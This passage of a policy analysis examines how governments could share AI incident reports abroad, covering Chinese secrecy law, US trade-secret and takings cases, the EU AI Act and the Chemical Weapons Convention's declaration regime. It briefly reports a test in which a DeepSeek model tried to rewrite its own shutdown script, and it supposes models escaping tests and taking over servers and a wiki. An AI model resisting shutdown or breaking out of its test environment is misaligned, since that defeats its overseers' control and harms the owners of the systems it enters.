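The State Secrets Law, last revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as defence. Companies cannot always know in advance what it protects, because secrecy officials decide doubtful cases. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison for obtaining a commercial database of Chinese oil wells. His defenders said officials had classified it only after the sale. An engineer at an AI laboratory considering whether to tell a foreign journalist about an accident would have to take that precedent into account.

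These laws do little to restrict what the government itself tells other states, since the same officials can approve the disclosure. But they do block disclosures made without the government's approval. If the Chinese foreign ministry tells Washington that no serious incident has occurred, no Chinese developer can safely contradict it.

### Compelling a firm and convincing a rival

Suppose Chinese firms report 90% of incidents to Beijing and Beijing passes on half of those reports, while American firms report half of their incidents to Washington and Washington passes on 90% of those reports. In both cases, the other state hears of 45% of incidents. If that state had put the chance of a serious incident this year at 20%, a year without a notice would lower its estimate only to about 12%. Greater control over firms therefore reassures a rival only as far as the rival trusts the government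 to pass on what the firms report.

A foreign government can learn a good deal about American AI firms without asking Washington. Hugging Face and Reuters each made one of OpenAI's incidents public, lawsuits may reveal more, and California law gives whistleblowers some protection.

China has fewer independent sources of information about its firms. Its courts answer to the Communist Party, and its censors can remove a news report within hours. For years, Beijing kept American inspectors from seeing the audit papers of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2023, police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for investors, and detained five of its local staff. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former US export control official in Beijing, argued for AI talks because talking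 is "how we get visibility" into where China is going.

The SARS epidemic of 2003 shows that a state with power over its institutions may still fail to collect information from them or disclose it to other states. On 3 April, the Chinese health minister said that Beijing had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, then wrote to the media that a single army hospital had 60, and the foreign press published his account. On 20 April, the government admitted to more than 300 cases in the city and dismissed the minister and the mayor. Army hospitals did not report to the health ministry, so the government had not collected the figures even though it could command every hospital. Other countries learned the truth because Jiang spoke out despite the state secrets law, which makes such disclosures very risky.

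Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that the English Crown could borrow far more after 1688 because Parliament could stop it from cheating its lenders. Rulers whom nobody could restrain found it harder to make believable promises. The same problem applies to a government that can order a laboratory to disclose an accident, because it can also order the laboratory to hide one and make its employees repeat the same story.

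The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that many authoritarian leaders depend on elites who can remove them, which makes their threats in military disputes about as credible as those of democracies. But her evidence concerns threats of force, and party elites who would punish a leader for backing down in a crisis might be content for him to conceal an embarrassing accident.

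China can more credibly promise lasting policy, since Xi has led the country since 2012, while Washington's 2024 AI channel did not survive a change of president. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings said that a "green light from the top" matters in China. But the same leadership can also withdraw its approval. In July 2024 Beijing suspended arms-control talks with Washington in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

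### What outsiders can see for themselves

The best reply on China's behalf is that anyone can download many of its most capable models, whereas American developers keep their best ones on their own servers. A British or American laboratory can test a DeepSeek model for hacking ability without asking DeepSeek or the Chinese government. American firms also publish less than they could. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), their safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules on who makes decisions.

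Published weights, like tests of a nearly finished model, reveal little about accidents during training or internal use. Beijing may also allow fewer releases. Officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Xi told a Shanghai conference in July that countries should encourage open source and that AI should stay secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concluded that China had not yet decided how to balance these aims.

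Chinese developers have been slower than American ones to publish safety work. In 2025 AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that no Chinese company had fulfilled the safety commitments it signed at the 2024 Seoul summit, although it called compliance elsewhere patchy too. DeepSeek was reported that September to have tested its systems for extreme risks without publishing details. Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a Singapore non-profit, told DigiTimes that American firms publish safety reports partly to raise money. Chinese firms may now feel some of the same pressure, since Z.ai and MiniMax sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and must tell investors there about events that could move their share prices.

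On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that covers much of what the state's filing rules leave out. It tests each model for help with cyberattacks, help with chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Before releasing weights, it repeats the tests without the filters that protect its online service, because those filters do not travel with a download. It then compares the model with its rivals in each area, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026):

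- A model weaker than the best open one can go out under standard procedures.
- A model that matches the best open one needs extra safeguards and the approval of an ethics committee.
- A model that matches the best closed ones also needs a documented margin of safety below DeepSeek's red lines.

These are relative standards, so each stronger open model, from any company, relaxes the checks on the next one. The committee draws its members from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal and product teams, among others, and invites outside experts only when necessary, as Liu (2026) reported in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. The company records the safety margin internally and has not promised to publish the full analysis. Chinese law does not require it to follow the policy, whereas California can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework.

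Concordia AI may be the more useful source for foreign governments, because it tests other organisations' models and publishes unflattering results. In July, according to AI Safety in China, it launched a new version of its frontier-risk monitoring platform and reported that several models had crossed a key threshold. About a week before DeepSeek's policy appeared, Concordia found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them, ChinaTechNews reported.

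DeepSeek has promised to list the risks it evaluated and its reasons for release in the published description of each future model. Foreign testers can download an open model and repeat the evaluation. If their results keep matching DeepSeek's, they will have some reason to believe the company about a model they cannot download.

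## May a government pass a firm's secrets to a foreign state?

The Chinese government can approve its own disclosures about Chinese AI firms, but American and European laws limit what officials can disclose about companies. If a US Commerce Department employee sent a developer's confidential incident report to the Chinese government, or even the British government, the employee might be committing a crime and the US government might owe the developer compensation. A government can avoid most of these obstacles by setting the terms for sharing before it collects the information.

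### What makes information a trade secret

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret only if its owner keeps it secret and it has economic value because other people do not generally know it, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains. California's definition is much the same. Owners do not have to register a trade secret, and it stays protected for as long as they keep it secret.

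Much of what a frontier AI developer knows could meet this test. A competitor could save months of work by learning its training methods, including the mix of data, the order of the training stages and the experiments that failed. Records of computing power show how much a developer spent on each stage, and sometimes when its next model will be ready. An unreleased model's abilities may qualify too, since a rival that knows what is achievable can direct its researchers accordingly.

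Other facts in an incident report would probably fail the test. If a model broke into a hospital, the developer would want to keep that quiet, but knowing the date would not help a competitor build a better model. The developer might lose customers because the news is alarming, but it would not lose a technical advantage.

Companies claim trade secrets freely. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to explain large price rises, and by May 2020 manufacturers had claimed 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (9th Cir. 2025). AI developers would probably claim them just as freely in their incident reports, and officials would have to decide which claims were valid.

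### What an official risks

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) forbids federal employees to disclose certain business information they learn through their work, unless the law authorises it. Offenders lose their jobs and face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. Besides trade secrets, the Act lists a firm's processes, operations, "style of work" and identity, so an official could break the law by naming the developer. It makes no exception for disclosures to foreign governments.

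Few officials would go to prison for passing a firm's secrets to a foreign state. Prosecutors must prove that the employee knew the disclosure was forbidden, according to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived guide for prosecutors. An official who warned Beijing on the president's written instructions would have little to fear, because prosecutors answer to the same president. The more practical threat is a lawsuit from the company.

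In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court explained how such a lawsuit would work. Chrysler had given a Defense Department agency reports on its employment of women and minorities, and sued to stop the agency from releasing them. The Court held that companies cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act, but can ask a court to review the agency's decision to disclose. A disclosure is "authorized by law" if a statute permits it. A regulation can also authorise disclosure if Congress gave the agency the power to make it and the agency followed the proper procedure, which usually includes public comment. The Labor Department's disclosure rules met neither condition, so they did not authorise the release.

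The September announcement of the incident channel with China is neither a statute nor a regulation. A president could argue that his constitutional power over foreign affairs authorises him to pass on the notices, but *Chrysler* did not consider that argument. Two existing statutes give firmer support:

- Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which Biden used for his AI surveys, lets companies request confidentiality, but the president can override it by determining that secrecy is contrary to the interest of national defence.
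- Under the Export Control Reform Act, the Commerce Department can release licensing information if the secretary determines that this is in the national interest.

A president could plausibly make such a finding to warn China that an American model was running uncontrolled in its hospitals' systems. But Congress did not write either provision for foreign notices, and officials would have to prepare the finding during the intrusion.

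The Trade Secrets Act does not bind the Californian officials who receive reports under SB 53, because they do not work for the federal government. If they forward a report to federal officials, the Act binds those officials.

### When the government has to pay

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay for private property it takes for public use. The Supreme Court applied this to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto, which made pesticides, had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on their health, safety and environmental effects to get permission to sell them. The law changed twice, and the Court reached a different answer for one of the three periods, as the Ninth Circuit recounted:

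- Before 1972, the law did not say whether the agency could disclose the data. Monsanto had no right to expect secrecy in an industry that the government had long regulated.
- Between 1972 and 1978, the law promised confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets. Disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking.
- After 1978, the law allowed the agency to disclose the safety data. A company that submitted data on those terms, in return for the right to sell its product, could not claim that the agency had taken anything.

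Even where the Court found a possible taking, it did not stop the agency from disclosing the data, because Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards. Under this rule, the government could still warn another state in an emergency, but it might later have to pay the firm a very large sum.

The US government's current arrangements with AI developers most resemble the middle period, because Trump's June executive order lets developers attach nondisclosure terms to the models they lend. Those terms make it more expensive for the government to share what it learns. A reporting law with no rule on disclosure would leave the question open, because AI lacks the decades of federal regulation that pesticides had. The safest course is to follow the third period's approach and tell developers, before they file anything, which facts the government may share with other states.

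The Oregon drug case gives some support to this approach. Oregon's law lets officials publish trade secrets when the public interest requires it. Drug makers argued that any such publication would be a taking. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in August 2025 and compared the law with the post-1978 pesticide rules. It added that a secret made up of many pieces of data might keep much of its value if the state released only some of them. By that reasoning, Washington could disclose one fact from an incident report and leave most of the developer's secret intact.

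The court decided only that publication would not always be a taking, because Oregon had never published a claimed trade secret. PhRMA (2026), the drug makers' trade association, complained to the Supreme Court that under this reasoning manufacturers could never bring a takings claim. In June the justices asked the federal government whether they should hear the case, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*.

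Developers could also argue that selling AI is not a privilege for which the government may demand something in return. In 2015, in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, the Supreme Court held that the government could not demand 47% of a raisin crop as a condition of letting farmers sell the rest. The Ninth Circuit distinguished that case because the state had long regulated the sale of medicines. A developer that needs no permission to sell a chatbot in Texas has a better argument than a drug company. The argument weakens if the developer needs an export licence, because then the government gives it something in return for the information.

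### xAI's case against California

The same appeals court is now considering how far trade secrets protect AI developers. Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train generative AI. The bill lists twelve topics, including who owns the datasets, how large they are, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned them (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026).

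Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and published a limited summary the next day. It claimed in the suit that California was taking its trade secrets without compensation, that the law forced it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and that the law was too vague to follow. In its motion, xAI called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that gave competitors a roadmap, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

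On 4 March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), but found xAI's complaint too general. The company had acknowledged that many developers' datasets overlap, and had not alleged that its own were unique or cleaned in a distinctive way, PPC Land reported. The judge also found the law clear enough, noting that xAI used the word "dataset" easily in its own complaint.

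xAI came closer on free speech. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they help customers choose between products. California therefore has to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and demands no more than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point, but thought it had not yet shown that it was likely to.

xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the decision on 18 November, and the court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. In July, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) defended the law as the equivalent of an ingredient label, since developers do not have to hand over datasets, algorithms or source code. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic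 posted their summaries without apparent difficulty. It takes more seriously the objection that the law applies to models released before it existed. A developer that trained a model in 2022 could not have allowed for a duty that California created in 2024.

A related ruling suggests how the court might treat compulsory incident reports. In November it let California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The court may be more willing to let states require facts from a company's own records than estimates and predictions. If so, a duty to report that a model entered someone's server would be easier to defend than a duty to predict the catastrophic risk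 it posed.

xAI objects to publication, which would inform all its competitors at once. A confidential report to the government is less damaging, and a notice to one foreign ministry comes somewhere in between. Under *Monsanto*, a firm loses its property right when it tells a secret to people who have no duty to keep it. Washington could therefore send the same file to an ally that had promised secrecy and leave the secret legally intact, but might destroy the secret by sending the file to a rival that had made no such promise.

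### What Brussels may send abroad

European Union law starts from a general duty of secrecy. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids EU officials to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, including information about businesses, even after they leave their jobs. Article 78 of the AI Act imposes a similar duty on everyone who helps enforce the Act, and it covers trade secrets and source code (Springlex, *Article 78 Confidentiality*).

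Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in countries outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements, and the two sides must already have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection.

The United States is also a third country. The AI Office holds OpenAI's report on the German wiki that the company's agents took over, but it would need an arrangement with an American regulator before it could send Washington the confidential parts. The paragraph also refers to regulatory authorities, so a foreign ministry or intelligence agency that answers a hotline might not qualify. The Commission would have more freedom to issue a warning that contained no business secrets, and the fourth paragraph of Article 78 preserves its existing rights and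 duties to spread warnings.

Developers might be able to delay a fuller disclosure. In a 1986 case about the chemical company AKZO, the European Court of Justice held that the Commission should have let the company go to court before giving its alleged business secrets to a competitor. A developer could ask for the same opportunity before the Commission sent the developer's files abroad. The delay would be reasonable for a yearly exchange of test results, but far too long for an alert.

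Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticised Article 78 because companies can claim trade secrecy with little evidence, while officials may have to litigate before they see the material. This criticism is somewhat weaker now that the AI Office can fine developers that withhold documents. Fines can help the Commission obtain the documents, but it still has to decide which parts it may send to the US or Chinese government.

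### Four lawful routes, and how drug regulators use them

The simplest way for a government to pass on a firm's secrets is with the firm's consent, since a company can waive the protection of its own secrets. A contract or licence condition could secure that consent in advance. The second way is under a statute that permits the transfer. The third is under an agreement between authorities, in which the recipient promises to keep the information confidential. The Chemical Weapons Convention has confidentiality rules of this kind for what private plants declare.

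The fourth route is to remove the secrets by combining or shortening the information. Totals that cover only a few firms can still reveal secrets. If Washington announced the combined computing power of three developers, any two of them could subtract their combined figures from the total and learn what the third had. A total for fifteen firms would be much safer, provided no single firm dominated it.

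The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used these routes for decades. Drug companies give it unpublished trial results and manufacturing details, and foreign regulators often review the same medicines. An FDA regulation lets the agency share confidential commercial information with a foreign counterpart. The counterpart must show in writing that it has the legal authority to protect the information, and must promise not to release it without the company's written permission or the FDA's confirmation that it is no longer confidential. The FDA must normally also have the company's agreement or determine that sharing would serve public health.

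Manufacturing secrets need stronger protection, and until 2012 the FDA generally could not share them without the company's consent. That year Congress created a procedure that requires the FDA's commissioner to certify that the foreign government has the authority and a "demonstrated ability" to protect trade secrets, and the two governments to sign an agreement. The FDA may then share information from factory inspections for civil regulatory purposes. It may also alert the foreign government to a drug that has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. In August 2017 the FDA and the European Union signed a commitment that allows European regulators to receive full inspection reports, including trade secrets.

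Congress could give the Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, similar powers, with the UK AISI and the EU's AI Office as its first counterparts. That would meet the *Chrysler* test, and developers would know the terms before they filed. The statute could also allow urgent alerts about models likely to cause serious harm abroad, as the 2012 law does for drugs.

The drug regulators' model would work less well with China. Foreign drug regulators can often demand the same files themselves from a company that wants to sell its medicine in their country. Chinese regulators cannot put that pressure on OpenAI, which does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China. An American official would also struggle to certify that Beijing protects AI secrets, given September's accusations that Chinese firms had copied American models. Still, two governments can exchange warnings without sharing their files. In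 2007 American and Chinese authorities agreed to alert each other to serious safety risks in food and animal feed.

### When the state's own secrets are the problem

A developer can waive protection for its own secrets but not for the government's. Officials need separate authority to give classified information to any foreign government, including an ally, and the agency that classified it normally has a say. So even if a developer consented to the release of all its scores on a classified benchmark, the government could still refuse.

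Nuclear weapon design is an extreme case, because the US government has long read the Atomic Energy Act as making such information secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. If an AI model correctly answered questions about building a nuclear bomb, the log of the conversation could be secret, and a trade-secret waiver would not change that.

Export rules are less of an obstacle than they might seem, because the main American controls on technology for hacking tools exclude information that people exchange to report a software flaw or respond to a cyber incident. The usual objection to telling China about such a flaw is that the Chinese military could use it before everyone else had repaired it.

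A confidentiality agreement solves the legal problem better than the security one. A company mainly fears that its competitors will read the report, so the recipient's promise of secrecy helps it. But the Chinese military could keep that promise and still use a security flaw the report describes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development, with extensive verification, and accepts that this could leak sensitive information.

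The two kinds of bar also differ in who can remove them. A US president can declassify most information on his own authority, but if he takes a company's trade secret, the government may have to compensate the company. The European Commission's *Recital 167* covers trade secrets and national security with one duty of confidentiality, but national security remains the responsibility of each member state. France or Germany could therefore hold up a notice on security grounds even if the developer had agreed to it.

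### A notice to Tokyo and Beijing

These rules would treat parts of a single report differently. Suppose that in March 2027 an American developer's unreleased model escapes from a test and enters a shipping company's servers in Yokohama and Ningbo. The developer files a report under a federal rule that includes its advance consent to share a short version. Japan has signed a confidentiality commitment like those the FDA uses, but China has not.

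| Field in the report | Legal bar | Security bar | To Japan | To China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Date, and whether the intrusion has stopped** | Slight | None | Yes, in the short version | Yes, in the short version |
| **2. Machines the model entered** | Slight for the developer; the shipping company may object | None | Those in Yokohama | Those in Ningbo |
| **3. Developer's name** | Section 1905 | None | Yes, by advance consent | Yes, by advance consent |
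| **4. Traces the model left, such as file names** | Moderate | Slight | Yes, by advance consent | Yes, by advance consent |
| **5. Software flaw the model used** | Slight, if it is in another firm's product | Strong until the maker repairs it | Yes, under the confidentiality agreement | After the repair |
| **6. How the model escaped the test** | Strong | Moderate | Full account, under the agreement | One sentence, by advance consent |
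| **7. Results of the model's hacking tests** | Strong | Strong if classified | To the testing body only, under the agreement | No |
| **8. Training method and computing power** | Strongest | Moderate | No, because Japan does not need them | No |

The first four fields would let engineers in Ningbo find the affected machines, search for what the model left behind and confirm most of the message from their own logs. None of these four fields would help a Chinese laboratory build a better model. The one-sentence version of the sixth field could read, "The test system had an unintended route to the internet, which the company has closed."

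The fifth field is the hardest to decide. If the software maker needs ten days to repair the flaw, the Ningbo servers stay exposed for ten days unless someone tells their owners to disconnect them. Even that advice could help others find the flaw, because AI models can now find flaws quickly once someone points them at the right product. But the model has already used the flaw in Ningbo, and the logs there may show how. American officials might therefore gain little secrecy by withholding details of the flaw, and would leave other Chinese companies at risk in the meantime.

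Chinese officials would want the seventh field most, because it would help them judge whether the next escape could be worse. Instead of the results, Washington might offer a comparison, such as a statement that the model was no better at hacking than models already on sale. If the statement was true, the developer could agree to it without revealing much.

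## How did the chemical weapons treaty bring private plants under international declaration?

No American statute specifies what information officials may give a foreign government about an AI developer. Congress passed such a law for chemical companies in 1998, after the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty, in force since April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its 193 member states must also declare many civilian plants, including private ones, because some ingredients of these weapons are everyday industrial goods. Phosgene gas killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics and pesticides. Governments could not ban it without closing those factories, so they agreed to keep track of who makes it.

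Article VII of the treaty requires each member state to pass laws that bind the people and firms on its territory. The treaty itself places no duty directly on companies. Each state must also name a national authority to deal with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate in The Hague. Britain's national authority is a team in the energy department. In the United States, the State Department holds the role, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also licenses exports of AI chips, collects companies' declaration forms.

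### One plant at 40 tonnes and at 250

The treaty sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with very few peaceful uses, such as nerve agents. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses. Industry makes many Schedule 3 chemicals, including phosgene, in large quantities. States must also declare plants that make other organic chemicals in bulk, because some of those plants could switch to weapons production.

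Suppose a private company opens a plant in Britain that makes 40 tonnes of phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical, each year. Under the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, Britain must declare any site that made more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the previous year or is expected to do so in the next. The company must supply the information under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. Splitting production between two workshops on the site would not avoid the declaration, because the UK government's guide to the declaration form, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), applies the threshold to the site's total.

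The company enters its figures in a secure online database. The national authority, which deals with about 350 organisations a year, then sends Britain's declaration to The Hague through the OPCW's secure system, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The declaration for a past year is due within 90 days of the end of that year, and the forecast for a coming year is due at least 60 days before it begins. If a company decides mid-year to start making phosgene, its government must declare the plan at least five days before production starts.

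The company knows that it made 40 tonnes, but the site's declaration gives only the lowest range, 30 to 200 tonnes. The declaration also names the site's owner, address and main activities, the building, and the purpose of the phosgene. Any other member state, such as China, can ask the OPCW for a list of declared sites. That list includes the owner, the address, the activities and the chemical, but not the amount or its purpose.

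This protection has a gap because each state must also declare its total national production of every Schedule 3 chemical. If a country has only one phosgene plant, OPCW staff can work out the company's output from the national total. No British organisation declared a Schedule 3 site in 2025, so a single British plant that began declaring would be in this position.

At 40 tonnes the plant would receive no routine inspections, because those begin above 200 tonnes. If the company expanded to 250 tonnes, its declaration would move into the next range, 200 to 1,000 tonnes, and the OPCW could select the plant for inspection. The OPCW chooses sites at random, but weights the selection to spread inspections fairly between regions and to take account of what it knows about each site. The treaty also limits a country with 60 Schedule 3 and other organic chemical sites to six inspections of them a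 year, and no country can receive more than 20.

The OPCW must give at least 120 hours' notice of a visit, which may last no longer than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Inspectors can look at the areas where raw materials arrive, the pipes leading to the reaction vessels, the outside of the vessels, the control equipment, and the storage and waste areas. They check that what they see matches the declaration and, above all, that the plant is not making a Schedule 1 chemical. They may take samples, but they see company records only if the host government agrees that this would help.

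The OPCW (2025) published these figures for the end of 2024:

| Type of site | Declared | Open to routine inspection | Inspected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Schedule 1** | 28 | 28 | 11 |
| **Schedule 2** | 457 | 229 | 42 |
| **Schedule 3** | 400 | 374 | 10 |
| **Other organic chemicals** | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 |
| **Total** | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 |

The 250-tonne plant would be one of about 375 sites that together receive ten visits a year, which makes the average wait 37 years. For Schedule 2 sites, which handle chemicals closer to weapons, the expected wait is roughly five or six years.

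### What the inspections find

In 2024 the inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" at the 200 sites, but in 108 cases they recommended that the state add information to its declaration, and in 11 they raised issues that needed further attention. Errors in declarations also led them to three plants that did not qualify for inspection. They took samples for analysis in only six of the 200 inspections.

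The OPCW can also check declarations without travel, by comparing states' trade reports. When a company in one member state sells a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical to a buyer in another, both states report the transfer. For 2023, the two reports showed discrepancies for 567 of the 807 transfers above the declaration threshold. Most were probably not fraud, since countries apply different rules about what to count. But with 70% of the records in conflict, a real diversion would be easy to miss.

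Some states also file their declarations late. By the end of May 2025, two months after the deadline, 83 states had declared their activities for 2024, 14 of them late, the OPCW (2025) reported. Industry inspections have not returned to their level before the pandemic. The annual number was 241 from 2015 to 2019 and fell to about 80 in 2020 and 2021. Member states approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 in the OPCW's (2025) two-year budget. Britain had pressed for a return to 241, and did so again in its 2026 *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. The OPCW's total budget for 2026 is about €83 million, of which €33 million is for verification.

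One visit in 37 years will not catch a careful cheat, particularly with five days' warning. The UK government (2016) described the process to companies as a "confidence-building measure" that should also deter violations. A member state with serious suspicions about another can use a stronger tool, the challenge inspection, by asking the OPCW to inspect any site there at short notice. No state had requested one by the end of 2024. A state whose request turned up nothing would be embarrassed and might face a request in return.

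Declarations are least useful when the government itself is lying. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared its weapons programme. OPCW experts then found so many gaps that the Assad government amended the declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research sites and six chemical agents. Of the 26 issues the experts raised, 19 were still open when Assad fled in December 2024. The state ran the programme, so it could not have blamed a company for the omissions.

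### How the treaty protects company secrets

A chemist may learn a good deal from seeing the pipes and valves in a rival's factory. The treaty addresses this risk in its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex). The OPCW may ask only for the minimum information it needs. A host state can identify equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection, and inspectors must consider its proposals for protecting them. Inspectors may not record anything they notice by chance that is unrelated to the treaty. Detailed plans of a plant can be kept locked up at the plant itself.

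The Bureau of Industry and Security's rules on *Confidential Business Information* let American companies cover confidential equipment or remove it from view, if the US officials escorting the inspectors agree that the inspectors do not need to see it. Arms-control specialists call inspection under such agreed limits managed access. The inspectors can still confirm what they came to check, such as the absence of a nerve agent, without learning how the company makes its product.

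A state also controls how the OPCW handles what it submits. It can mark information as "restricted", "protected" or "highly protected", and it has the final say over the label, according to the OPCW (2008). The United States marks all the facility information in its declarations as "protected". OPCW staff in The Hague see confidential files only if their work requires it, and the OPCW must give the state concerned 30 days' notice before clearing an employee. Where practical, the OPCW stores data in a form that does not identify the factory. Governments that receive information from the OPCW must protect it at the same level.

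If a secret leaks anyway, the company has little recourse against the OPCW. OPCW employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The director-general can punish those who break them and, in serious cases, lift their legal immunity so that a national court can try them. But the Confidentiality Annex exempts the organisation itself from liability. American companies can instead seek compensation from the US government under the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* for harm that international inspectors cause, including the loss of trade secrets.

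Section 404 of the same Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, bars officials from releasing a company's confidential business information in response to a freedom-of-information request. But the information "shall be disclosed or otherwise provided" to the OPCW and other member states, as the treaty requires. An official who deliberately leaks it to anyone else faces up to five years in prison, compared with one year under the general Trade Secrets Act, and the penalty extends to OPCW staff. The government can also release information if it decides that doing so is in the national interest, but it must normally give the company 30 days' notice and hear its objections.

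Section 404 addresses both of the legal obstacles that an AI incident report would meet. It gives officials the authorisation that *Chrysler v. Brown* requires, and it weakens any *Monsanto* claim for compensation, because a chemical company knows before it files that its data will go to The Hague. Confidential information still includes plant designs, chemical structures and the quantity of any chemical a company uses or makes. The phosgene tonnage is therefore secret under American law, but officials must still send it.

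### Three years without American declarations

The United States ratified the treaty on 25 April 1997, four days before it took effect. Supporters had hurried to meet that deadline so that Americans could serve as inspectors and help set up the OPCW. Initial declarations were due 30 days after the treaty took effect, at the end of May. The US government declared its own weapons stockpiles and factories on time, but it could not declare private plants because no law yet required companies to tell it what they made.

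A dispute over Iran sanctions delayed the law implementing the treaty in the United States, though neither the chemical industry nor a majority in Congress opposed it. The main chemical trade association supported the treaty, and the Senate took up an implementing bill within weeks of ratification, as recorded in the Congressional Record's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997* (1997). But the House attached its version to a bill that would have punished foreign firms for helping Iran's missile programme. President Clinton opposed those sanctions and vetoed the combined bill in June 1998. Congress eventually put the chemical provisions into a large spending act, which Clinton signed on 21 October 1998.

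After the statute passed, companies still had no forms for reporting. In June 1999 Clinton issued an executive order that divided the work among government departments. The Commerce Department proposed its *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* in July and completed them at the end of December. Companies then reported to the department, and the United States filed its industry declarations in the spring of 2000, almost three years late. The statute had taken 18 months, the executive order another eight, the regulations six more, and the reporting and filing about four.

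Over those years the United States was in breach of a treaty it had helped to write, and its domestic difficulties were no excuse in international law. Britain received nine inspections of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites in 1998 and 1999, while American companies received none. European and Japanese companies complained that they faced a burden their American competitors did not. The breach also made it harder for American diplomats to criticise other states for late or incomplete declarations.

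The formal consequences were slight. Article XII lets member states suspend the rights of a state that fails to comply, but they did not use it against the United States. They first suspended a member's rights in 2021, when they took away Syria's vote. Member states might have been less patient with a smaller country. In a two-party arrangement, an American president could not count on the same patience from China, which could stop sending its own notices.

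Congress also limited what inspectors could do. The treaty forbids reservations to its articles, so Congress wrote its conditions into domestic law. Section 307 of the 1998 Act allows the president to refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. Another provision bars inspectors from sending samples taken in the United States to a laboratory abroad. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition relating to low concentrations of Schedules 2 and 3 chemicals* also exempts American companies from reporting a mixture that contains less than 80% of a Schedule 3 chemical, although the treaty's members agreed in 2000 that declarations could leave out only mixtures of 30% or less.

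The American ban on exporting samples matters little at a phosgene plant, where the treaty already requires the host state's consent before samples go to an outside laboratory. It would matter in a challenge inspection, because other governments would have to trust an American laboratory to analyse evidence against the United States. The power to refuse inspections is a more serious departure from the treaty, which lets a state facing a challenge inspection protect sensitive areas but not refuse the inspection. Critics warned that other countries would copy these exemptions and that the United States could then hardly object. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the conflict between the treaty and the American law has never been tested.

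Congress would probably ask for similar exemptions in any law on AI declarations, and with better reason, since some frontier models now run on classified military networks. American negotiators could prepare by writing a narrow national security exemption into the international agreement. Each side would then know in advance what the other might withhold. The agreement could also require a state to say when it uses the exemption, so that Chinese officials would at least know that Washington was withholding something.

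### What AI could borrow

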